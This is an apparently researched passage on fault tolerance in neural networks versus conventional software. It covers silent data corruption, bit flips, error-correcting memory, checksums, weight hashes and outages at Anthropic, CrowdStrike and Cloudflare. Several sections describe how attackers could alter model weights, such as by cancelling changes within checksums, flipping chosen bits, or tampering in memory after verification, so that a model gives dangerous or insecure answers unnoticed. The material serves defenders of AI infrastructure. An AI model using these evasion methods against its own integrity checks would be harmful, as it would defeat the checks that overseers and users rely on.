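At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. On August 29, a routine change to how it distributed traffic made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first message, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

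On September 4, engineers corrected the routing bug, 30 days after it appeared. They removed the other two faults between September 2 and 12. The incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on September 17.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy. If a model normally gets 80 percent of a 1,000-question test right, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points. Sending 0.8 percent of the questions to the wrong server would lower the score by only 0.64 points, even if the model answered all of them wrong. If only a fifth of those answers changed from right to wrong, the drop would be 0.16 points, and the test would need about 250,000 questions to distinguish it from chance.

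The test questions also have to pass through the same routing as users' requests, or the test can't detect a routing error. Anthropic said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it added a check for unexpected characters. Privacy rules had also slowed the investigation, because they limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

### One answer, one machine or every copy

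Silent data corruption, a wrong hardware result that raises no error signal, can do three kinds of harm, and each needs a different remedy.

A processor may miscalculate once while a model is answering. The error spoils that answer and perhaps the rest of the conversation, but running the request again usually fixes the problem. A defective processor, however, will make more errors.

A flipped bit in a weight stored on one machine can affect every answer from that machine until someone reloads the weights. Other machines still hold correct copies, so comparing answers across machines can reveal the damage.

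An error during training can change the finished model, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. When the developer copies that model to every machine, all the copies have the same damage, so comparing them does not reveal it and reloading the weights does not remove it.

### What faulty machines do to training

In 2021, researchers at Meta and Google published papers on silent errors in their data centres. A defective device may produce such errors only at certain loads or temperatures (Ma, Pei and colleagues, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025). Meta later reported that silent corruption caused six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 processors. That is one every nine days for the whole system, or one roughly every 400 years per processor. Google estimated one event every week or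 two while it trained Gemini. Meta's count includes only traced errors, and the average per processor is misleading if a few defective devices produce most of them.

Ma and colleagues studied such devices. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its checks because of silent errors. Some had begun to fail only after use in training. They ran the same training on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that performs every operation in a fixed order. Healthy machines then produced identical numbers, so any difference had to come from a hardware error.

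Error rates varied widely between machines. On the worst one, 2.9 percent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. On the mildest machine that produced errors, the highest rate was less than one in 100 trillion, and three machines produced none in this test. Errors often came in bursts and depended on the machine's workload, so a diagnostic test that slows a machine down can hide the defect. One machine rarely produced errors when the researchers stopped to compare every intermediate result, but its results were wrong at every step when they compared less often.

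Ma and colleagues next measured the gradient, which determines how a training step changes the weights. The error never exceeded 5.1 percent of the gradient's size. When they let errors accumulate, the training loss looked the same as on a healthy machine, but the weights drifted away from the correct ones. The drift was similarly fast on most machines, whether errors were common or rare. A small error seems to be enough to make the weights diverge, and ordinary training then widens the difference.

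Training on a faulty machine can change a model's weights without making the model less accurate. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice tasks, and most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The models disagreed on some answers, but no more than when a healthy machine received the training examples in a different order.

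In the one disastrous exception, a faulty machine produced a model with zero accuracy on a reading-comprehension task, compared with 90.8 percent on the healthy machine. The model's loss had jumped near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Similar jumps earlier in training, on other machines, did no lasting harm. Any accuracy test would catch this failure, but it is harder to tell whether the drift in the other models changed something that multiple-choice tests don't measure, such as their refusals of harmful requests.

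In these experiments, a single faulty machine did all the training. A large run averages gradients from many machines, which would dilute a small error from one of them but do little to dilute an enormous one.

Two methods published in 2026 aim to catch harmful errors without repeating the whole computation. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious weight updates and recompute the latest step when they find one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in the part of attention that determines which tokens to combine caused lasting deviations. They recompute that part and monitor others, which lengthens training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent. They tested this method with injected faults on two small models, and real defects may behave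 differently.

Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare group of machines that repeats the work of one training group at each step. With 64 training groups, this adds about 1.6 percent to the computation, but the spare group checks each training group only once every 64 steps. If a defective group makes an error in one step out of 100, finding it takes 6,400 steps on average. The training run therefore needs to keep weights saved before that period began.

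### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data. Each check bit records whether a chosen group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap so that each possible single-bit error causes a different set of checks to fail, which lets the hardware identify the wrong bit and flip it back. A common design adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which requires 12.5 percent more storage. It corrects one wrong bit and detects two.

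This protection is very strong when flips are independent. The earlier example of a model with 8 billion weights had a 12 percent chance of at least one flip per period. With error correction, harm requires two flips in the same group of 72 bits, and the chance of that anywhere in the model is about five in a trillion. But real faults are not always independent. The H100 system described earlier logged ten double-bit errors, which this design can detect but not repair. Three or more flips in a group may go undetected or cause the hardware to flip the wrong bit. The memory also does not detect a wrong number that the processor calculated and then stored correctly.

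Error correction makes deliberate bit flips harder. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes an attack that uses electrical interference to change memory the attacker has never accessed. Error correction would undo a single such flip, but an attacker who can place several in one group of bits might get past it. Error correction does not protect against an attacker who can write new weights normally, because the hardware then computes matching check bits.

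A scheme with less overhead relies on the network's own tolerance for damage. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes earlier work on image networks that replaces the last bit of each weight with a parity bit, chosen so that the number of ones in the weight is even. If a later check finds an odd number, the software sets the weight to zero, because a corrupted weight may be enormous, while the other weights can usually make up for a missing one. Accuracy stayed above 85 percent with up to two flips per 100,000 bits. The check misses two flips in the same weight because they leave the parity even.

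### Checksums on matrix multiplication

A small example shows how the checksums that Huang and colleagues used can check the product of a table of activations A and a table of weights W:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, row 2 | 3 | 4 |
| W, row 1 | 5 | 6 |
| W, row 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Correct result, row 1 | 19 | 22 |
| Correct result, row 2 | 43 | 50 |

Adding the two rows of A gives (4, 6), and multiplying this by W gives (62, 72), which matches the column totals of the result, 19 + 43 and 22 + 50. A second check uses the row totals of W, which are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by the column vector (11, 15) gives 41 and 93, which match the row totals of the result.

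Suppose the processor produces 30 instead of 22. The second column then adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the first row to 49 instead of 41. The error must be where that row and column meet, and both totals are 8 too high, so the software can subtract 8 from that entry and continue.

The column check does not detect an error in a stored weight, because the processor still multiplies the damaged numbers correctly. For example, flipping one bit of the integer 6 in W turns it into 14. The first row of the result becomes 19 and 30, and the second becomes 43 and 74. The column totals are 62 and 104, which match the product of (4, 6) and the damaged W.

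The row check can catch this error if the software saved the totals 11 and 15 when the weights were known to be good. The row totals calculated from them should still be 41 and 93, but the actual totals are now 49 and 117. An attacker can evade this check by raising one weight and lowering another in the same row by the same amount, which leaves the saved total correct.

The share of extra computation depends on how many tokens the model processes at once. The column check adds about as many multiplications as one extra row of A. That increases the number of multiplications by 0.1 percent for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but by 100 percent when the model generates one token for a single user. In that case, the saved row totals need much less extra computation, since they add only about one extra column to W.

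Both checks are limited by rounding errors in floating-point addition. The software has to ignore small mismatches, so it can miss small hardware errors. Ma and colleagues found that checksums did not reliably detect the errors of their faulty machines, and concluded that repeating the computation may be the best method. Huang and colleagues got better results, but they tested injected bit flips, where a few enormous errors cause most of the harm. Checksums may detect those errors well and still miss many of the small ones that real defects produce.

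### Limits on activations

Software can also protect a network by recording the normal range of each activation and replacing any value outside it with the nearest limit. If a bit flip turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768 and the activation it multiplies is 0.2, the output is wrong by about 6,550. If normal outputs lie between −10 and 10, limiting them to that range keeps the error to at most 20. This requires one comparison per value, as well as measuring the ranges on varied texts and again after further training.

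Outlier channels and massive activations make the limits hard to set in a language model. A single limit for the layer must let these through, so it would also allow an error thousands of times larger than a typical value. A lower limit would cut off massive activations that the model needs. Separate limits for each channel are better, but they miss wrong values within the normal range, so an attacker can still use sign flips.

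### Hashes of the stored weights

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file or a region of memory. Changing even one bit almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different set of weights with the same hash. An operator can calculate the hash of the approved weights, keep it somewhere safe and compare it with the hash of the weights in use. This comparison also detects changes that an attacker has designed to cancel out in a simple total.

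A hash check has to read every weight, so operators run it at intervals. With an hourly check, a random bit flip goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. An attacker could also change the weights after one check and restore them before the next. Hashing doesn't detect calculation errors. It also covers only the data the operator included, so omitting the quantization scales would leave one of the most vulnerable parts of the network unprotected. If the weights were damaged during training, a hash calculated afterwards will match the damaged weights.

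### Repeated computation and fixed test prompts

Running everything twice and comparing the results doubles the computation, and it detects little damage if both runs use the same damaged weights or the same defective processor. A second machine with its own copy of the weights is better, provided that both machines perform their operations in the same order. Otherwise, ordinary rounding differences can cause false alarms.

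Operators who mainly want to find lasting damage can repeat a sample of requests. If they repeat 1 percent, and the damage changes 5 percent of answers, one request in 2,000 will reveal it on average. A busy service would handle 2,000 requests quickly, but most of the wrong answers it gave before then would already have reached users.

Fixed test prompts require even fewer resources. The operator stores the correct outputs for a set of prompts, then regularly reruns the prompts and compares the results. Comparing the model's scores for possible tokens is more sensitive than comparing text, because the scores can change well before a different token gets the highest score. Karamat and colleagues describe LM-Fix, a method that compares the last layer's output for one fixed input with a stored reference. LM-Fix also keeps data for repairing damage, and uses up to 5 percent more memory in total.

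A fixed test input may never use the damaged part of the network, especially in a mixture-of-experts model, where a short prompt reaches only some of the experts. LM-Fix also misses bit flips that barely change the model's output, and an attacker who knows the test input can choose changes that leave its output unchanged. Operators can reduce these gaps by using many prompts, keeping some secret and changing them often. The prompts should include harmful requests that the model ought to refuse, because ordinary quality scores can stay high while the model becomes less likely to refuse.

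The protections differ in the faults they catch:

| Protection | Flipped bit in a stored weight | Wrong calculation | Deliberate change to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | corrects one per group, detects two | no | makes bit flips harder; does not stop ordinary writes |
| Checksums | only with saved totals | yes, if larger than the rounding errors | no, if the changes cancel out |
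| Activation limits | only if it causes an extreme value | only if extreme | no |
| Cryptographic hashes | at the next check | no | yes, if the check is trustworthy and the change is still there |
| Repetition on a second machine | if the answer changes | if the answer changes | only if the second copy is untouched |
| Fixed test prompts | if the prompts use that weight | only if it recurs during the test | unreliable, especially if the attacker knows the prompts |

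### Finding and repairing the damaged part

Most of these checks show that something is wrong but not where. *BitFlipScope*, published in December 2025, is a method for finding the damaged part of a language model and repairing it without retraining.

If a clean copy is available, the software runs the same inputs through both models and compares their activations after each block. The first block with a clear difference is the likely source. The software then compares the layers inside that block and uses hashes to find the altered table of weights. For a model with 16 blocks, this search reduces the number of individual weight comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million. Restoring the correct table brought back full accuracy in every case that Karamat and colleagues tested.

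Reloading the whole model would be simpler, but they argue it is often impractical because moving so much data is slow and saved copies can be corrupt too. An operator who has stored a separate hash for each table could also find the damaged table directly. The method is most useful when the operator has neither a clean copy nor these hashes.

In that case the software relies on the bypass around each block, which makes the block's output x + f(x). The software changes this to

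x + αf(x)

and tries values of α from 0.6 to 1.4. In a healthy block this changes the loss only slightly. In a damaged one, the loss rises sharply when α is above 1 and falls when it is below 1, because a smaller α weakens the corrupted contribution. The software adds up the changes in loss for each block and looks for one that stands out from the rest.

This identified the damaged block in all four positions tested in each of two Llama models, and 64 test questions were enough in the smaller one. Setting the block's contribution to zero then restored much of the accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test:

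| Model | Intact | One flipped bit | Damaged block switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

Karamat and colleagues report that this recovers 80 percent or more of the lost accuracy. Guessing scores 25 percent on this test, so the repaired models kept about 70 percent of their original margin over guessing. They may also have lost particular abilities, such as mathematics. Switching off a block is therefore a temporary repair, and it would probably fail for the first block, which language models can't work without.

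The experiments used bits chosen to cause severe damage, and scores of 3 or 4 percent are far below random guessing, which makes the damage obvious. Milder damage would be harder to notice, and probably harder to locate by changes in loss.

### When the machine itself is compromised

An attacker who controls the computer can avoid some of these checks. In October 2026, Lyngaas reported for CNN on research by the security company Eclypsium, in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The chipmaker Nvidia was a partner in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

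何 (2026) describes two examples in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, researchers altered a model's weights remotely and raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such attacks take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

The report *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure* explains why checking the weights at the start is not enough. Its central point, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), is that a component with enough privileges can change the model in memory "after the normal verification steps have completed". The stored file would still pass its check. Hashing the weights again in memory would help, but the same component could alter other data that affects the answers, including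 the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), adapters (small add-on sets of weights), and the temporary state of a conversation.

The checking software may also be unreliable if it runs on the compromised machine. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, lists firmware, memory controllers and management processors among the parts of the system that control a running model. An attacker with control below the operating system might be able to interfere with what the checker reads or reports.

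General test prompts do little to detect a narrow change. Geller quotes an example from the report in which a model writes code with weaker security checks. Such a model could still answer ordinary test questions correctly.

The demonstrations show what an attacker could do after gaining deep access, but they do not measure how often attackers gain it. Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of infrastructure, but two independent hardware-security experts reportedly endorsed the findings. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route.

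Operators can also ask for evidence about the machine itself, a process called attestation. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes a version in which the manufacturer vouches for each device's identity before shipping, the device produces signed statements about its state, and a separate verifier checks them against a policy. This makes it harder to run a model on altered firmware unnoticed, but only for the components that the statements cover. A valid statement from the start of the day also can't show whether somebody changed the memory later.

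### From alarm to repair

An operator can combine these methods in five steps:

1. Detect. Collect hardware error counts, checksum failures, activations outside their limits and the results of fixed prompts. Track the length and language of answers as well, since damaged models may repeat one token endlessly or produce unexpected characters. Record these by machine and by software version, because a fault on one server disappears in an average over thousands. User complaints belong in the same record.

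2. Confirm. Run the suspicious request again on the same machine and on a known-good one, with fixed settings. If only the first machine is wrong, compare its weights with the approved hash. A mismatch indicates damaged memory or tampering, while a match makes a calculation fault or a software difference more likely. If both machines are wrong, look for a recent software change or a problem in the model itself. If the error doesn't return, keep the machine under suspicion, because many hardware defects are intermittent.

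3. Isolate the machine. Stop sending it requests, including follow-ups from users already connected to it. Save the logs and a copy of the damaged weights before changing anything. In training, remove the machine and find the last saved weights from before the first known error.

4. Reload known-good weights from a copy stored elsewhere, after checking its hash. Reload the quantization scales, adapters and system prompt too. If tampering is possible, restore the firmware and operating software first, or use another machine, because a compromised computer can alter the new copy as well. For a training run, go back to the saved weights and repeat the later steps on healthy machines.

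5. Recheck the hash, the fixed prompts and the hardware under full load, since a defect may appear only when the machine is busy. If errors return with correct weights and software, replace the hardware. Then use the logs to estimate when the damage began, and repeat or review any important answers the machine gave after that time.

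## How brittle conventional software is by comparison

The hashes, checksums and reload procedures that protect a network are conventional programs, which textbooks call brittle. Two computer scientists gave general reasons for that view in the 1980s, and large outages still provide examples. But researchers have found that many random changes to ordinary programs do no harm. Engineers have also long known how to build systems that degrade gradually from parts that fail abruptly.

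### Why a small change need not have a small effect

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas explained why he had resigned from a panel on computing for the American missile-defence programme. He compared software with products that engineers trust, such as analog systems. Continuous functions describe these systems, so a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. An engineer can test an analog system at a few points and rely on its behaviour in between.

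A digital system jumps between separate states, and neighbouring states need not behave alike. If a system has only a few states, engineers can test them all. Computer hardware has a vast number, but it consists mostly of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software has a vast number of states and very little repetition, so neither method works.

A neural network avoids part of this problem because its layers repeat one simple operation and its output varies smoothly when the weights change slightly. But each unit has its own learned weights, so testing one unit shows nothing about the next. Flipping just one of the bits that store a weight can also change the output abruptly, because it can change the weight by a large amount.

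In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), Dijkstra wrote that a violinist who slightly misplaces a finger plays slightly out of tune, but changing one bit of a program "can have the most drastic consequences".

Dijkstra added that redundancy and error correction don't essentially change this brittleness. In principle he was right, because a code that corrects one error per group of bits still fails when a group has several. But error-correcting memory makes failures from bit errors much rarer, which matters a great deal to a machine's owner.

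Both arguments are about the effects a small change can have, not how often those effects occur. Parnas was also more concerned with design mistakes than with damage to a working program.

### Two outages that began with a small mismatch

CrowdStrike's security software runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company sends the software new detection rules as data files, without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one of these files caused the crashes of July 2024.

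In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that filled in those fields supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the test rules and the first rules sent to customers all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value.

On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did specify something for the 21st field. Its checking software approved the rule because it was also built for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the program tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20, and Windows crashed. The company did not release such rules in stages, so it had no chance to catch the fault on a small group of computers first. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the Windows installations were back online.

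Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), it began when engineers changed a database's access permissions. One query worked correctly only if it had access to a single set of tables, and after the change it returned duplicates.

The results of that query went into a file listing the features, or traits of a web request, that a machine-learning model uses to distinguish bots from people. Cloudflare distributes a fresh copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the newer version of the program that routes traffic failed because it could not handle the error. Websites that depended on Cloudflare began to show error pages at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic did not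 return to normal until 14:30.

In both cases, undamaged machines ran their programs as written, and an unusual piece of data exposed an existing mistake. Extra copies of the same software would not have helped, since every copy contained the mistake.

Cloudflare's machine-learning model was inside the system that failed, but the fault was in the ordinary code around it, so a more tolerant neural network would not have helped. Every neural network needs such code to load its weights and pass it inputs, which is why most of the crashes that Chai and colleagues caused in language models came from illegal memory addresses and similar errors.

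Some parts of Cloudflare did degrade gracefully during the outage. Its email service lost one source of information about senders and caught less spam, with no critical effect on customers. Most new logins through its access service failed, but people already logged in stayed logged in.

Outages are a biased sample, of course. Companies don't publish twelve-page reports about configuration mistakes that had no effect.

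### How often a random change does harm

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random changes to the code of 22 programs, such as deleting, copying or swapping instructions, and reran each program's tests. More than 30 percent of the changed programs still passed. The result held for several programming languages and for changes to machine instructions.

Passing tests is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. A changed program may pass because the change has no effect, as when it swaps two independent steps, or because no test checks the behaviour that changed. CrowdStrike's faulty rule type passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test, then worked in the field for months.

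Schulte and colleagues found only a limited relation between the share of harmless changes and how much of the code the tests covered. This suggests thin testing doesn't explain the whole result. However, coverage only measures which code ran, and a test can run a line without checking what it did.

Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2018) removed most of this doubt in *Correctness Attraction*. They chose ten programs whose output they could check completely and disturbed each one as it ran, for instance by adding 1 to a number at one point in a calculation. Many of the disturbed runs still ended with the correct output.

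Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, moving smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, and then doing the same with each side. If a fault makes it pick a different item, the sort may take longer, but the list still comes out in exactly the right order.

Hardware masks many faults before they can affect a program. In *Characterizing the Effects of Transient Faults on a High-Performance Processor Pipeline*, Wang, Quek and colleagues (2004) flipped single bits in a detailed simulation of a processor. Fewer than 15 percent of the flips caused an error that reached the software. A flip has no effect if the processor overwrites the bit before using it, or if the bit is in an idle part of the processor.

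Chai and colleagues found that 21.7 percent of language-model runs went wrong after one bit flip. They flipped only bits that an instruction was about to read, which leaves out the idle parts, so the two figures don't show that networks are worse. But the figures also don't support the idea that a typical hardware fault stops an ordinary program and leaves a network working.

Conventional programs seem to cope badly when changes accumulate. If a third of random code changes are harmless and changes act independently, a program with five random changes passes its tests only 0.4 percent of the time. By contrast, the image classifier VGG-11 lost no noticeable accuracy until about 60 percent of the units in a layer were removed. The comparison is rough, since one instruction may be a large part of a small program, while one weight in a language model is one of billions.

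The classroom statement that computers fail catastrophically at "the slightest degradation" is therefore wrong about typical faults. It is more accurate about the worst faults, but those can also make neural networks fail catastrophically. In one language model, two deliberately chosen sign flips reduced accuracy to zero.

### Gradual decline from brittle parts

Engineers who need a dependable conventional system arrange its parts so that it keeps working when one of them fails, rather than hoping that faults will be harmless.

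The simplest way to make a conventional system tolerate errors is replication. Suppose three computers do the same calculation and the system takes the majority answer. If each is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong only 0.03 percent of the time. But if all three run the same faulty program, voting doesn't correct the fault, because they all give the same wrong answer.

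Long calculations also use checkpoints, which are saved copies of the work so far. In *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026) analyse a cluster at Meta that saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds. They assume that detecting a fault takes 60 seconds and restarting takes six minutes. On average, a fault occurs halfway between two checkpoints, so the job loses 125 + 60 + 360 seconds, or about nine minutes. Most of that time is spent restarting, and saving checkpoints more often would recover very little of it.

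Checkpointing also has a sharp limit, because a system makes no progress once faults arrive faster than it can restart. *SPARe* (2026) includes simulations of very large training clusters under such conditions. A cluster with checkpoints alone completed only a few training steps in the time that other schemes needed to finish. In addition to using checkpoints, those schemes had several groups of machines do overlapping work, so that losing one group didn't force a restart. The best version took two to three times the computation per step.

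Load shedding protects against too much work rather than broken parts. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second, but 1,200 arrive each second, and users give up after five seconds. If the server accepts them all, the queue grows by 200 a second. After 25 seconds, a new request has to wait five seconds, and from then on the server produces answers that nobody is waiting for. If it refuses 200 requests a second instead, it can keep serving the other 1,000, so it loses 17 percent of requests rather than all of them.

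Cloudflare had this problem during its recovery. A backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded its control panel for another 50 minutes, until engineers raised the number of logins it could process at once.

A more radical approach is to let a program continue after an error that would normally stop it. *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a compiler that adds a check to each memory access. The added code discards any write outside the proper area of memory and returns a made-up value for any read there. Widely used Linux servers compiled this way kept serving legitimate users after attacks that triggered their memory errors.

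With such a check, CrowdStrike's program would probably have received a made-up 21st value and kept running. Customers' computers would have worked, but one detection rule would have given arbitrary results. That would have been much better for a hospital or an airline, but the fault, unlike a crash, might have gone unnoticed.

### Parnas's four conditions

Parnas knew about "fail-soft" software, which keeps working in a reduced form after a failure, but he had seen it succeed only under four conditions. Neural networks need something similar to each of these conditions, though the last takes a different form.

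| Fail-soft software needs | A tolerant neural network needs |
|---|---|
| failures that people can predict from past experience | real faults that resemble those in its fault model |
| component failures that are rare and independent | the same, at least for the probabilistic guarantees of El-Mhamdi and colleagues |
| excess capacity | the same; an associative memory that is nearly full tolerates almost no damage |
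| deadlines that the system can miss without lasting harm | a task where a slightly wrong answer does no lasting harm |

The last row differs because a conventional system usually detects a fault and recovers from it, which takes time, and then gives the exact answer. A network with a missing weight needs no recovery step, because the remaining weights produce an answer in the usual time, though it may be less accurate. The network's behaviour suits a braking controller better in that respect, because the controller can't wait for a restart. A payroll system can wait a few minutes but can't accept an approximate salary.

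Networks also need a condition that isn't on Parnas's list, which is a limit on how large a wrong value can be.

Parnas thought none of his four conditions held for missile defence, where the enemy would influence which parts failed and when. The first two conditions also fail for a neural network, for the same reason, when an attacker chooses which bits to flip.

### Why Meta keeps processors idle

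AI companies use these conventional methods on a very large scale. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* reported that more than 11 percent of the processors in Meta's Prometheus cluster had failed or were idle spares. ServerNews based its story on one in The Register, which was based on a post by Meta's engineers. The cluster groups its processors in sets of 72, with 64 in use and eight (11.1 percent) on standby.

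In *Inside Prometheus*, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) explain that such measures are necessary because the processors in a training job work in lockstep, so a problem on one machine can slow or stop all of them. In this sense, training a network is as brittle as any conventional program, however many faults the finished network can tolerate. When Meta trained its Muse Wonder models, interruptions occurred about once every 47,000 processor-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 processors would be interrupted about every 28 minutes.

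ServerNews also reports about 11 interruptions a day for every 8,000 processors, down from about 1,000 a year earlier. That is one interruption per 17,500 or so processor-hours, while Lee and colleagues report one per 47,000. The two figures probably cover different periods or count interruptions differently.

Keeping spare processors idle reduces useful output less than the share of idle processors suggests, because the alternative also requires spares. Quirk and colleagues compared two designs for a cluster of about 74,000 processors. With eight spares in every rack, about 12 percent of the processors were idle, and the useful output equaled that of 61,134 processors. When the only spares were whole racks, 8.6 percent of the processors sat idle in those racks, and the useful output equaled that of 59,821.

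The advantage of about 2 percent arises because idle processors leave more power for the others in the same rack, which then run 3.4 percent faster. Without that gain, the design with spares in every rack would be about 1 percent behind by these figures.

Spares of this kind replace a failed processor, but some engineers want the system to keep running without replacing it. When one processor fails, the simplest response is to drop the whole group it works with, so a small fault removes many healthy processors. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) estimates that covering these losses could take about 2,500 spares for a job on 32,000 processors. It proposes a method that lets a damaged group continue with fewer processors. The method is designed to degrade gracefully, with speed falling only in proportion to the share of processors that have failed.

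Netflix is like Meta in this respect. InfoQ's *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026) describes the company's layered health checks, automatic repair and fault-tolerant training.

### Does the tolerance belong to the network or to what it runs on?

If engineers can make conventional systems tolerate damage, tolerance may have little to do with neural networks as such. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they defended the view that the mind works on structured symbols, as a conventional program does. One of the connectionists' arguments against that view was that brains survive moderate damage and conventional computers don't.

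Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that resistance to damage depends on how a system is physically built. A symbolic program would tolerate local damage if it ran on a memory that spreads each item over a wide area, such as an optical memory. Similarly, spreading an item over many units in a network protects it only if those units are in different physical places.

This is clearly right for today's hardware. A language model may spread a fact over millions of weights, but if all of them are on one chip and that chip fails, the fact is lost along with everything else. Error-correcting memory protects a payroll program and a neural network equally well.

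Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that a system can resist damage concentrated in one place and still be vulnerable to damage concentrated in some other way, such as by a physical property like voltage. The top exponent bits of a network's weights are a good modern example, because they are scattered throughout memory and errors in them do far more harm than errors in the bits next to them.

They argued that a symbolic system need not stop when no rule fits exactly, since it could apply rules to the degree that they fit. They also thought connectionist models of the time were "every bit as graceless" in how they failed. Their example was a 1986 language model that behaved unnaturally when given incomplete information, but this is a case of bad input and doesn't show how such models respond to damage.

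In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant. They also thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn had missed why distributed representations tolerate damage. They argued that if a memory merely spreads each item out, enough damage destroys the item and leaves nothing useful. In a distributed representation, similar items have similar codes, so when damage makes the code for one fruit unreadable, the network tends to settle on a related item, such as apricot.

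This is a real difference, and some of the evidence in earlier sections supports it. When Wen, Sun and colleagues pruned a language model, the first token of a lost answer typically still ranked third or fourth among the candidates. A damaged error-correcting code returns the wrong bits or reports an error, with no tendency toward nearby meanings.

Related errors are a strength of the theory for a psychologist who wants to explain the mistakes of patients with brain damage, but for an engineer they can be better or worse than nonsense. Writing "apricot" in place of another fruit does less harm than nonsense in a casual conversation, but it may do more harm in a list of a patient's allergies, because nobody would think to question it.

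Chater and Oaksford also challenged their opponents to build a symbolic system with these properties instead of asserting that one was possible. If it were easy, they wrote, programmers would already be using it. For hardware failures, the methods at Meta and elsewhere have met the challenge. These methods don't make a damaged program return a related answer, and most of their users wouldn't want that.

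### Noticing, finding and fixing a fault

Whether conventional software reports an error when it fails depends on how it was written. On the day of the outage, Cloudflare was running two versions of its routing program, and both received the same bad file. The newer version produced error pages. The older one reported no errors and gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many genuine visitors.

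Conventional software fails loudly when a programmer's check catches an error or the hardware rejects an illegal address. A neural network has few natural places for such checks. Almost any list of numbers is a possible set of activations, so a wrong one looks much like a right one unless it is extreme.

A conventional program often leaves a precise record when it crashes. The record CrowdStrike published shows which driver failed, the instruction it was executing and the address it tried to read. Engineers could use these details to trace the crash to the missing 21st value.

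Engineers can't always find the cause quickly from such a record. At Cloudflare, only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. The company's status page, which runs on separate systems, coincidentally went down at the same time. Engineers suspected an attack, and it took them about three hours to stop the bad files.

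Engineers can find a damaged weight in a network by comparing the network with a clean copy. A wrong answer from undamaged weights is much harder to trace, because no single instruction produced it and most of the weights contributed to it.

Reloading a network's weights undoes physical damage exactly, just as reinstalling a program does. But conventional software is clearly easier to repair when the mistake was there from the start. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs to 21 and added a check on the length of the list, and neither change should have affected its other rules. Retraining a network to correct one answer changes weights that many other answers share, so the developer has to test those answers again.

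Engineers can sometimes go further and prove that a conventional program is correct. Dijkstra thought they should, because testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. In 1985, Parnas wrote that many researchers expected logic to do for software what continuous mathematics does for other kinds of engineering, but that practice had not yet confirmed this and even small software systems were still far out of reach. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues have since proved the correctness of an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code (*seL4*, 2009). Their proof rules out mistakes like CrowdStrike's, but it assumes that the hardware works properly, so it doesn't protect against a flipped bit.

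El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bounds for neural networks limit how far the output can move when units fail, but they don't show that the output was right to begin with. Proving that would require an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for sorting a list but not for summarizing a news article well.

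## What the tolerance can count for in a reliability case

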